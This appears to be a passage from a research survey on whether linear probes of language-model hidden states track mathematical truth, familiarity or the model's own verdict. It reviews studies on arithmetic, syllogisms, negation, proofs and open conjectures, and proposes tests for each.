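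The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that an attack did not take place would count as containing a falsehood.

This mechanism could produce a truth direction for sums if calculation replaced memory in its first step. The mechanism treats the answer that occurs most often with a subject as true, and a sum that nobody has written has no most frequent answer to remember. But a model that can add predicts 933 after "347 + 586 =" and could compare this prediction with the number in the text. It could make this comparison only after the calculation, which is consistent with probes finding the truth of one-operation equations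 in late layers. The model may not make the comparison at all, however, since *The Validation Gap* found that small models check a solution in earlier layers than those where they do the addition.

It is less certain that training rewards a model for tracking whether sums are correct. Wrong sums may cluster in a careless pupil's homework, but in a worked solution, the steps after an error are often correct calculations using the wrong number. A simple test would be to put several wrong sums in a prompt and measure whether the model then gives a lower probability to the correct result of a new sum.

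If a direction formed this way, it would represent whether the written result matches the model's prediction, so it would follow the probability of the result rather than how often the equation occurs. Even if "2 + 2 = 5" is a well-known phrase, it would still be a mismatch for a model that predicts 4.

### A test with four kinds of statement

Research on logic shows why it helps to vary two properties separately. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave ten models syllogisms (two premises and a conclusion) and asked whether the conclusion followed. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world, which is different from being probable text. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered correctly without written reasoning.

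| | Conclusion true in the real world | Conclusion false in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Argument valid | 100% | 61% |
| Argument invalid | 68% | 98% |

The model often accepts an argument because its conclusion is true, which the overall accuracy of 82% does not show. The directions for "valid" and "true" also overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models the paper examines most closely, compared with at most 0.13 for the directions of two unrelated judgments. Adding the "true" direction could change a model's answer about validity. A probe trained only on valid arguments with true conclusions and invalid ones with false conclusions could therefore detect the wrong one of these two properties and still look accurate.

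The same design would work for arithmetic, with truth and familiarity as the two properties. The table shows the scores a probe should give under different hypotheses if the model adds well.

| What the probe reads | True, familiar: 2 + 2 = 4 | True, unfamiliar: 347 + 586 = 933 | False, familiar: 2 + 2 = 5 | False, unfamiliar: 347 + 586 = 934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | High | High | Low | Low |
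| Truth, with a weaker signal in unfamiliar text | High | Slightly high | Low | Slightly low |
| Familiarity | High | Low | High | Low |
| Probability of the whole equation | Highest | Low | Medium | Lowest |
| Probability of the result | High | High | Low | Low |

The most informative test compares true, unfamiliar equations with false, familiar ones. A probe that tracks truth should score the true equations higher, with an AUROC near 1, while one that tracks familiarity should score them lower, with an AUROC near 0. If the probe tracks a truth signal that weakens in unfamiliar text, the AUROC should still be above 0.5, but the probe's scores for true and false equations should be closer together when the equations are unfamiliar. No one seems to have run this test on arithmetic.

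The main difficulty in separating truth from familiarity is finding enough familiar falsehoods. "2 + 2 = 5" is famous and "1 is a prime number" is a common mistake, but these examples differ from three-digit sums in much more than familiarity. Researchers could create familiar falsehoods by fine-tuning a model on them. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains small models on one fixed wrong answer for each of the 81 sums of two single-digit numbers, then measures the probability of every candidate answer from 2 to 36. The manual reports no results.

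This kind of training would make the wrong answers probable as well as familiar, so researchers would have to change it for the four-cell test. They could add randomly chosen three-digit sums to the training text, some with right results and some with wrong ones, and attribute them all to a particular pupil. They would leave out other sums from the same range, so that the familiar and unfamiliar sums were equally hard. They could then check whether the wrong results had stayed improbable by measuring the probability of each result outside the pupil's sentences.

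Even a perfect score on this test would not show whether the probe follows truth or the probability that the model assigns to the result, because both predict the same pattern in all four cells. The predictions differ only on sums that the model gets wrong, where the probable result is false.

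## Do probes report truth or the model's own verdict?

Only the equations a model misjudges can show whether a probe follows truth or the model's verdict. Suppose a model judges 1,000 equations, half of them true, and gets 900 right. A probe that reproduces the model's verdict gets the same 900 right and the other 100 wrong. A second probe reads a noisy truth signal that is correct 90% of the time, whether or not the model judged the equation correctly.

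| Probe | Correct when the model is right (900) | Correct when the model is wrong (100) | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the verdict | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Reads a noisy truth signal | 810 | 90 | 90% | 82% |

The two probes are equally accurate overall, but on the model's errors one scores 0% and the other 90%.

If the model accepts too many equations, most of its errors are false equations, and a probe that labels everything false will score very well on those errors. The AUROC within the errors avoids this problem, since it is 1 for a probe that follows truth perfectly and 0 for one that follows the verdict, but it requires both false equations the model accepted and true ones it rejected. There may also be too few errors to measure accuracy precisely. A model that is right on 90% of 300 test equations makes only 30 errors, so a probe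 accuracy near 50% on them has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points.

No one seems to have run this test on models' ordinary mistakes about plain equations. In Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, the probe was right on most of the problems that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, so it was not just reproducing the model's answers. However, part of its success could come from a better threshold.

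*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* contains the closest test on equations, which uses fine-tuned models. In the addition task, the model accepts an equation in Bob's prompts only when the first digit of the result is one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's problems and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The table rescales AUROC so that 0% matches a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and 100% matches a probe trained and tested on correct labels in Alice's prompts.

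| Operation | Difference in means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 87% | 74% |
| Subtraction | 68% | 51% |
| Multiplication | 74% | 73% |
| Modular addition | 66% | 63% |
| Squaring | 63% | 59% |

For subtraction, the scale runs from an AUROC of 0.37 to 0.90, so 68% corresponds to about 0.73. These probes clearly track truth more than the model's own verdict, though the result may not hold for ordinary mistakes.

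### The training data can decide which one a probe follows

A probe trained on Alice's prompts could follow either the truth or the model's own verdict, because the model makes no deliberate errors on those prompts. Adding some of a model's errors to the training data may or may not be enough to fix this.

For example, the first entry of a hidden state could be 3 if the model accepts an equation and −3 if it rejects it, and the second entry could be 1 if the equation is true and −1 if it is false. A true equation that the model rejects would then have the hidden state (−3, 1), and a probe that follows truth should give it a positive score.

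| Share of training equations the model misjudges | Method | Direction | Score for (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Difference in means | (6, 2) | −16 |
| 10% | Difference in means | (4.8, 2) | −12.4 |
| 10% | Logistic regression, run long enough | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 50% | Difference in means | (0, 2) | 2 |

When the model misjudges 10% of the training examples, the difference-in-means probe still follows the verdict, because the model accepts most true equations. Logistic regression finds the truth entry, since that entry alone separates all the training examples. Real hidden states are noisier, so a few errors might not be enough for logistic regression either. When the model misjudges half the examples, the verdict cancels out of the difference in means. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used roughly this balance when it found the correct digits in cases where the model's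 output was wrong.

So of two probes on the same model, one can follow truth and the other the verdict.

### An axis found without truth labels

Lu and colleagues extracted a "judgment axis" from a model's opinions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation and needs no truth labels. They compared it with a second axis, extracted in the same way from simple factual claims.

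One of these comparisons used 1,000 equations of the form *a* + *b* = *c*, with *a* and *b* between 1 and 100. Half had a randomly chosen wrong result, and the prompt asked whether the equation was right or wrong. Positions on the two axes correlated at 0.988 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and above 0.78 in all eight models. Lu and colleagues don't report how well either axis predicted the models' answers or the truth of the equations.

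They do report this for another task, 100 statements about the alphabetical order of two letters, such as "'a' comes before 'b'". Half of the statements were true.

| Model | Correlation of positions on the two axes | Similarity of the two directions | AUROC for the model's answer | AUROC for truth | Model's answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
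| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

The paper is unclear about which of the two axes the AUROC values describe. This matters little for most of the models because positions on the two axes are almost interchangeable, but it could matter for Llama-3.1 8B.

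In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's answer better than it predicted the truth. The gap was widest in Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B. Qwen2.5 3B's axis had an AUROC of 0.719 for truth. If its scores follow bell curves, even a well-chosen threshold would classify only about 66% of statements correctly, while the model's own answers were 69% correct. The axis therefore doesn't seem to hold any information about truth that the answers lack. The 14B model is less useful for this comparison because its answers were nearly always right.

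This is good evidence that the largest variation in these hidden states follows the model's verdict, but only at the position tested. Lu and colleagues recorded the states at the end of a prompt that asked for "right" or "wrong", where the model is about to produce one of those words, so we would expect the upcoming answer to account for much of the variation. At the full stop of a plain equation, with no question attached, the main variation could be something else. A probe trained on truth labels could also find a smaller truth signal at either position.

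### A biased threshold can hide a usable signal

Mistral-7B's axis ranked true letter statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.887, even though Mistral-7B got only 51% of the statements right, which is close to chance. A better threshold would raise accuracy to about 80% if the scores follow normal distributions.

The two results are compatible only if Mistral gave nearly all the statements the same answer. Because the axis predicts Mistral's answers perfectly, some threshold on it must separate the statements Mistral labeled true from those it labeled false. If that threshold had split the statements evenly, an accuracy near 50% would mean that about 25 false statements ranked above 25 true ones, and the AUROC could not have been much above 0.75. Repeating the calculation for other splits shows that Mistral must have given the same answer to at least 87 of the 100 statements.

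Mistral's axis therefore follows the strength of the model's verdict as well as its direction. The strength contains a lot of information about truth, which the answers lose because the threshold between yes and no is in the wrong place. This complicates the test on errors, because a probe that read only this graded verdict could, with a better threshold, be right on many of Mistral's errors and appear to follow truth. A stricter test would first fit a threshold to the model's own yes-or-no margin, then count as errors only the statements the model still misjudges.

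A threshold can't explain the results for Qwen2.5 72B, the one model whose axis predicted truth better than it predicted the model's answers. With 50 true and 50 false statements, there are 2,500 pairs of one true and one false statement, so an AUROC of 0.999 means that the axis puts only two or three pairs in the wrong order. The best threshold therefore misclassifies at most two statements. The model misjudged 22, so this threshold correctly classifies at least 20 of the statements the model got wrong. No threshold on the axis reproduces the model's answers, because the axis predicts them with an AUROC of only 0.938.

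In the largest model, the main axis comes close to passing the test on errors, though on letters and not on sums. The axis comes from a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and later layers may add other influences, such as a preference for one of the two answer words. This is only one model, and the 32-billion-parameter model doesn't show the same pattern.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

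Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses directions learned from number comparisons when it labels statements about Spanish words as true or false. Each prompt gave two labelled examples, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:". They shifted the model's hidden states along these directions, just far enough for the probe to score the average false statement like the average true one.

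Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a group of statements. For false statements shifted towards true, the effect is

E = (D(shifted) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

If D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.31, then E = 0.71/1.0 = 0.71. An effect of 0 means the shift left D unchanged, and 1 means the model classified the shifted statements as true with the same confidence as it does true statements. The same formula applies to true statements shifted towards false, with the roles reversed.

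| Training comparisons | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" only | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger" only | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
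| "Larger" and "smaller" | Burns and colleagues' method without labels | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

In the 70B model, each of these directions made the model reject true statements almost completely. The model must therefore use something along them when it judges Spanish words, even though the probes were trained only on numbers. In the 13B model, three methods were all over 95% accurate on the Spanish statements, but their effects when shifting false statements ranged from 0.07 to 0.26, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses its direction.

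Part of the difference between methods may come from the size of the shift. A shift along the difference-in-means direction covers the whole distance between the two averages, while a shift along any other direction is shorter because it covers only the part of that distance that lies along that direction. Comparing shifts of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from the direction itself.

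These experiments are much better evidence that the model uses these directions than that the directions represent truth. They measure the model's own choice between TRUE and FALSE. Either shifting a truth signal that feeds into the verdict or shifting the verdict directly would change that choice. Even a direction fitted to likely text had an effect of 0.68 on false statements in the 70B model, though only 0.27 on true ones.

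Lu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct a row of Xs followed by a choice between two words. Shifting its hidden states along the judgment axis made it more likely to choose words like "correct" over "incorrect", but had no clear effect on choices such as "apple" or "banana". There was no statement to judge, so the shift evidently favors positive words in general, and "TRUE" may be one of them. Reversing the answer key, so that the model must write "FALSE" for true statements, would help to check this. A shift towards truth should then make "FALSE" more likely, while a preference for positive words should make "TRUE" more likely.

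The same axis also affects written reasoning. When Lu and colleagues shifted the model towards a wrong answer, it often wrote a justification to match. In one case, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically by stating that "i" comes before "h". The model can surely recite the alphabet, so the shift seems to have changed which answer it would endorse, and the model then wrote reasoning to support that answer. This fits a verdict better than a representation of truth, though a strong false signal about truth could have produced the same text.

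### Would a truth signal be the model's belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann warn that an accurate probe may not reveal a model's beliefs. They draw on Harding's three conditions for a pattern in the hidden states to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

For equations, a probe's accuracy is evidence for the first condition, and an intervention can test the second. The third is less obvious. People can believe false things, so if a probe detects a model's beliefs, it should sometimes classify a false equation as true because the model has miscalculated. On this view, a probe that matched the truth even when the model had miscalculated would be a poor guide to the model's beliefs, though it could be useful for correcting its answers. Lie detection calls for a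 probe that follows the model's internal verdict when its stated answer differs. Which kind of probe is better depends on its use, so a test on the model's errors can't settle the question alone.

They also support their objection with experiments on LLaMA-30B, using probes that were small neural networks rather than linear ones. At the last layer, these probes classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly but only 40.8% of their negations. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to only 52.6%. The method of Burns and colleagues reached only 50% to 57% accuracy, mostly because its probes had learned to detect the word "not".

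Levinstein and Herrmann attribute this last failure to the method's requirement that two opposite scores add up to one, which many properties besides truth also satisfy. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is one. In arithmetic, P could be "the model's own calculation gives this result", and the consistency requirement can't distinguish truth alone from truth combined with P.

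Marks and Tegmark respond mostly with practical changes. They used simpler statements and trained probes on statements together with their opposites, and found that the probes generalized better, particularly to new negations. Their interventions test whether the model uses what the probe detects, which accuracy alone cannot show. But neither the training changes nor the interventions separate a statement's truth from the model's own verdict, which is the rival property that matters most in arithmetic.

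In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identify three flawed assumptions behind existing truth probes and propose a probe with more than two classes. An extra class would make sense for equations with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. A model may not have reached a verdict on this equation, but a two-class probe still has to label it true or false.

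None of this implies that models have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann also reject that conclusion, because keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text. They regard whether models have beliefs as an open empirical question.

### The answer-basin hypothesis

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for the verdict reading. It proposes that probes for correctness mostly measure the probability the model assigns to each answer. An answer's basin is the set of all continuations that lead to it, and the basin's mass is their total probability. After "37 + 15 =", the basin of 52 includes "52", "fifty-two" and a worked solution that ends in 52.

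They predict that before the model answers, its hidden state should reflect how concentrated the probability is, measured as the sum of the squared masses. After an answer, they predict that the hidden state should reflect that answer's mass relative to those of other answers to the same question. The table applies both predictions to a sum that a model gets wrong, using invented masses.

| Result for 6,417 + 2,388 | Mass | If the probe reads mass | If the probe reads truth |
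|---|---|---|---|
| 8,795 (the model's answer) | 55% | Highest | Low |
| 8,805 (correct) | 40% | Second | High |
| 8,905 | 5% | Lowest | Low |

The concentration here is 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05² = 0.465. For an easy sum with 98% of the probability on one answer, it would be about 0.96. A probe at the equals sign could therefore detect that the model is unsure about the harder sum without containing information about which result is right. On GSM8K word problems, probes correctly ranked pairs of questions by concentration 75% to 78% of the time.

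To test the second prediction, Yu and colleagues trained probes on correct and wrong answers under two conditions with the same labels. The correct answers had more mass in the aligned condition, and the wrong answers had more in the conflict condition. Across four models and three multiple-choice datasets, every probe trained in the aligned condition picked the correct answer more often than a baseline that used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and every probe trained in the conflict condition picked it less often than the baseline.

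Another experiment trained probes only to rank wrong answers by mass, using no correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still picked the correct answer 78% of the time, against 50% for the baseline. Mass must therefore be enough to explain much of what a correctness probe can do. It may not be the whole explanation, because the more probable wrong answers may also be closer to the truth in some way.

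The evidence from mathematics is harder to interpret. For GSM8K, Yu and colleagues sampled 128 worked solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and had each probe choose one. The aligned probe chose a correct solution for 78.72% of 188 test problems and the conflict probe for 70.74%, a difference of 15 problems. If the conflict probe had learned to prefer improbable answers, one might expect it to do much worse. But any probe will succeed on a problem if all 128 solutions reach the right answer, and without knowing how many problems were like that, we can't tell how much of the 70.74% reflects a preference for correct answers.

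In their steering tests on Gemma-3-4B, which covered social bias and safety questions, a shift constructed to favor correct answers favored whichever answer was already more probable, even if it was wrong. This also bears on the earlier interventions, because the same could happen with a truth direction fitted to easy equations. On sums the model gets wrong, shifting along that direction might only make the wrong answer more probable.

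The hypothesis predicts how a probe ranks different answers to the same question, but a truth probe must use one threshold for every equation. It doesn't predict whether 52 after "37 + 15 =" should score above or below 8,795 after "6,417 + 2,388 =". Yu and colleagues did not test true and false equations, but the three-result design in the table could test the hypothesis fairly on them. It needs sums that the model gets wrong and a probe trained on other sums, preferably including many that the model also gets wrong. If the probe consistently ranks the correct result above the one the model finds more probable, probability mass alone can't explain the probe's scores.

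## What is known about theorems, proofs and unproven conjectures?

Outside arithmetic, linear probes can separate true from false statements about familiar definitions and rules of logic. There is little evidence on harder mathematics. No one seems to have published a linear truth probe for theorem statements, the intermediate states of a computer-checked proof, or open conjectures, and the closest work on whole proofs relies on attention patterns.

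### Definitions and rules of logic

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, had Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements of each of four kinds: definitional, logical, empirical and fictional. Half of each set was true. They took a fifth kind, ethical statements, from an existing dataset. These are some of the mathematical examples:

| Kind | True | False version |
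|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles. | four sides and four angles |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | a never equals c |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Logical | The contrapositive of "If P then Q" is "If not Q, then not P". | "If Q then P" |

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of the kind they were trained on. They also transferred well between all five kinds of statement; for example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

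These statements are short, and most of them probably occur in the training data in nearly the same words, so we can't tell from this result whether the probe detects truth or familiarity. The wording of the false statements may also help the probe a little. Ying and colleagues made them by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not" or "never". If a third of the false statements contained such a word and none of the true ones did, a classifier using only that cue would have an AUROC of 0.67. That is well below 0.95, so this shortcut could explain only part of the result.

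Logical truth also seems to be partly separate from other kinds. When Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets together, the first shared direction classified only 85% of the logical statements correctly, its lowest accuracy on any dataset. After removing the shared directions from the hidden states, they still found directions that worked for one kind of statement but barely for the others. A general-purpose truth probe may therefore do worst on the statements that most resemble mathematics.

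The probes failed on harder questions when a user pushed for a particular answer. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, including some on abstract algebra, and added a biography in which an expert user endorsed one option. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely separated answers where the model switched to the user's option from answers where it kept its original choice (AUROC of about 0.55). This held even when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so every switch was to a wrong answer. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well, so the hidden states did contain the information. The format may partly explain the failure, since an answer that just names option D looks very different from a statement about triangles.

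### Do probes respect "not", "and" and "or"?

Theorems combine simpler claims, so a probe for theorems would have to handle the words that connect them. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether probes can do this, but only on factual statements. They trained four kinds of probe, three of them linear, on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

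| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negation came from the models, not the probing methods. The trend supports this conclusion, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so transfer marked as successful in the table may be only slightly better than chance.

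They also trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to both kinds of pair, and did better with "and" on three of the topics. However, a probe could pass both tests without responding to the connecting word, for example by just counting how many of the two parts are true (0, 1 or 2).

| Parts that are true | Sum | "S and T" | "S or T" |
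|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | True | True |
| One | 1 | False | True |
| Neither | 0 | False | False |

The AUROC is 1 among the "and" statements, where true ones score 2 and false ones 1 or 0, and also among the "or" statements, where true ones score 2 or 1 and false ones 0. The probe fails only when the test mixes the two types, because "S and T" and "S or T" both score 1 when exactly one part is true. Training and testing on both "larger" and "smaller" comparisons solves the same problem for numbers.

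### Does the conclusion follow?

A theorem claims that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, so logical validity is the closest property that researchers have probed. Villuri and colleagues found that a probe can identify valid conclusions even in kinds of argument it was not trained on.

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied syllogisms using 1,280 arguments that cover all 64 arrangements of the premises. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, shifting the hidden state along a single "validity" direction reversed nearly all of the model's judgments. But they computed the direction by grouping the arguments according to the model's judgments rather than their actual validity. The direction therefore captures the model's judgment by design, and can't show whether the model has any further information about validity.

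Written reasoning raised the accuracy of the model's verdicts from 82% to 95% and cut the effect of the conclusion's real-world truth on them from 35 percentage points to about 10. A probe that reads the hidden state before any written reasoning may therefore miss much of what the model can work out about an argument.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to studying proof. It tested transformers (the type of network behind language models) on artificial logic problems, and used a logic solver to determine which facts were provable. The linear probe was not trained on these labels, so it can't have learned to do the deduction itself. Instead, the researchers rotated the intermediate hidden states to line up with the model's output and read provability from the rotated states. In models with more layers, the provability of intermediate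 steps became readable from tokens throughout the problem. The result covers only problems within the range used in training, and none of them were theorems in ordinary mathematical language.

### What would a probe for theorems need?

*NaturalProofs* (2021) contains about 32,000 theorem statements with proofs, many of them from the online encyclopedia ProofWiki. False theorems are harder to obtain because researchers would have to write them, and clumsy ones would be recognizable from their wording.

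The examples in *Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggest how to write better statements for probe datasets, although the paper did not examine hidden states. Every vector space has a basis. Modules generalize vector spaces, and some have no basis, so replacing "vector space" with "module" makes the theorem false. In other theorems, the same replacement leaves the statement true. A dataset with both kinds would stop a probe from relying on the word "module".

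They asked seven language models to restate theorems in the vocabulary of a more general field. Their main result is that 60.6% of the rewrites covered more cases than the original, usually because the model had left out an assumption that the original vocabulary implied. Some of these broader statements are still true, but others are not, so labelling every paraphrase of a theorem "true" would introduce errors.

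Formal languages avoid this ambiguity. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every assumption is explicit and a computer checks each step. *VERITAS* (2026) shows a model several unfinished Lean proofs and asks for the probability that each can be completed in a few more steps. The model states these probabilities in its output, but a probe could try to predict the same thing from activations. It would need careful labels, because a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the goal is unprovable. To be sure that a goal is false, researchers need a proof of its negation. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) changes activations to help models write proofs, but does not use them to detect whether a statement is true.

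Proofs are also difficult to probe line by line, because a probe would have to judge each line in light of those before it. For example, a valid proof by contradiction that √2 is irrational begins with the false assumption that √2 is a fraction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested pairs of a premise and a hypothesis and concluded that truth directions are sensitive to context. Whether they respond to context correctly over a whole proof is untested.

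### The nearest work on proofs

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, had seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters read 454 Lean proofs of competition problems, and tried to tell the valid proofs from the invalid ones. The method has three steps:

1. At each layer, treat the tokens as points in a network. The strength of the link between two tokens is the average of the attention each gives the other, combined across the layer's attention heads.
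2. Calculate the basic patterns in which values can vary over this network, from smooth ones, where strongly linked tokens have similar values, to rapidly changing ones.
3. Measure what share of the hidden states' total squared size lies in the rapidly changing patterns. Valid proofs tend to have a lower share.

This method isn't a linear probe, because it squares the hidden states and the network is different for every text. It has no trained weights, but a researcher still needs labelled proofs to choose the layer, the measure and the threshold. When Noël made these choices on data separate from the test proofs, accuracy was 82.8% to 85.9%, depending on the model.

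Authorship could explain all of that accuracy. People wrote the 154 proofs originally labelled valid, and language models wrote the 300 labelled invalid. Noël later relabelled 33 to 51 of the model-written proofs as valid, because Lean had rejected them for technical reasons such as a missing import. Even with the new labels, a classifier that only recognized human writing would be right on 403 to 421 of the 454 proofs, or 89% to 93%. (The number of relabelled proofs also depends on which model read them, which is odd, since the validity of a proof does not.)

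Two smaller tests address this problem. The first compared 16 of the relabelled proofs with 16 model-written proofs that contained real errors. One measure, of how well connected the attention network is, separated the groups by 1.30 standard deviations, and the other measures showed no significant difference. The second test deleted steps from human-written proofs or put in the wrong lemmas, which raised the average share of rapid variation from 0.331 to 0.378, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold would classify about 71% of these proofs correctly. Some of the signal therefore probably comes from the content of the proof, though deleting steps also makes a text shorter and less coherent.

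Noël also reports that the attention measure achieved 98% of the AUROC of supervised probes in a proof-search test, so trained probes can pick out good proofs at least as well. But this result concerns whether a proof is valid, and an invalid proof can end in a true theorem.

### An open conjecture has no label

Nobody knows whether an open conjecture is true, so researchers can neither train a probe on it nor check the probe's output. A probe trained on settled statements will still produce a score for the conjecture. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that if the score is 0.5, the model may be undecided, or the probe may not work on this kind of statement.

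One study addresses part of the problem by adding a third class to its probe. A statement is "true" if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports it, "false" if that knowledge sufficiently supports its negation, and "neither" otherwise. The training examples for the third class use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." In tests on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-class probes often confidently labelled statements with invented names true or false, even with an added procedure that allowed them to abstain. Three-class probes did much better.

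A conjecture may not belong in the "neither" class, because that class describes the model's knowledge and not the state of mathematics. If nearly all of a model's training text about a conjecture treats it as probably true, the model may give it enough support to count as "true", even though no proof exists. A probe trained on invented names might also learn to detect strange words, and so miss a famous conjecture, which contains none.

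A mathematical version could use questions in ordinary words that the model can't work out in a single reading, such as whether the 40,000th prime number ends in 7. A computer can quickly answer these, so researchers would know the truth even though the model presumably wouldn't. They could also check that the model's stated answers were no better than guessing.

A conjecture as written can need a different truth label from the one mathematicians had in mind, because its exact wording can decide whether it is true. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. Two of its answers were correct only because the written version left out a condition that the original problem required. In one case, the model could set a number to zero, which made the equation trivial.

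### Checks that need no labels

Researchers can still check whether a probe's scores for open conjectures are consistent with one another. If the scores are probabilities, they should satisfy two rules:

- p(S) + p(not S) = 1
- p(S) ≤ p(T) whenever S implies T

Suppose a probe gives a conjecture a probability of 0.70 and its negation 0.55. Under the first rule, the two should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.25, so at least one must be wrong, whether or not the conjecture is true. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures the violation as (p(S) + p(not S) − 1)², which is 0.0625 here, and discusses extending the idea to larger sets of related statements. With a three-class probe, the "true" scores for a statement and its negation should instead sum to one minus the probability of "neither".

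As an example of the second rule, let S be the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and T the claim that at least one such pair lies above 10^1,000,000. S implies T, so a probe that scores S higher than T is inconsistent. The rule also applies to the claims Bao and colleagues tested, since "S and T" implies S, which implies "S or T".

The second rule is safer for most probes. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it still works if the scores are all too high or too low. The first rule needs scores that behave like real probabilities. But the second rule is a fair test only if the model can infer that S implies T. When the implication is itself a difficult theorem, a violation may just mean that the model hasn't learned the theorem. Researchers would also need many pairs, since random scores satisfy the inequality half the time.

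Passing these checks proves little, because a probe that gives every statement 0.5 satisfies both rules. A probe can also satisfy the first rule just by detecting the word "not", which is how Burns and colleagues' method went wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for a belief-like representation: coherence, accuracy, uniformity across subjects and use by the model. A model's representation of conjectures could be perfectly coherent and still be wrong about most of them.

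Probe scores for factual statements are fairly close to coherent. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used three-class probes on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They scored a statement P, another statement x and the combination "Given x, P". In the logic they use, the combination can't be more probable than P. The scores rarely satisfied all the rules exactly, but the median adjustment needed to satisfy them was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. Part of this consistency may come from the training labels, which already followed the rules. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on mathematical statements.

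### Conjectures settled after the model's training

Some conjectures have been settled only recently, and these offer a way around the labelling problem. A model trained before the solution appeared can't have read it, but researchers now know the answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using such time-based data for their "neither" class. The following version for conjectures is a proposal, and no one seems to have run it:

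1. Choose a model whose training ended before the conjectures were settled.
2. Fit the probe, its layer and its threshold on older theorems and refuted claims, and then change nothing.
3. Score each new conjecture in wording from before its solution.
4. Ask the model the same questions, and compare its stated answers with the probe's.

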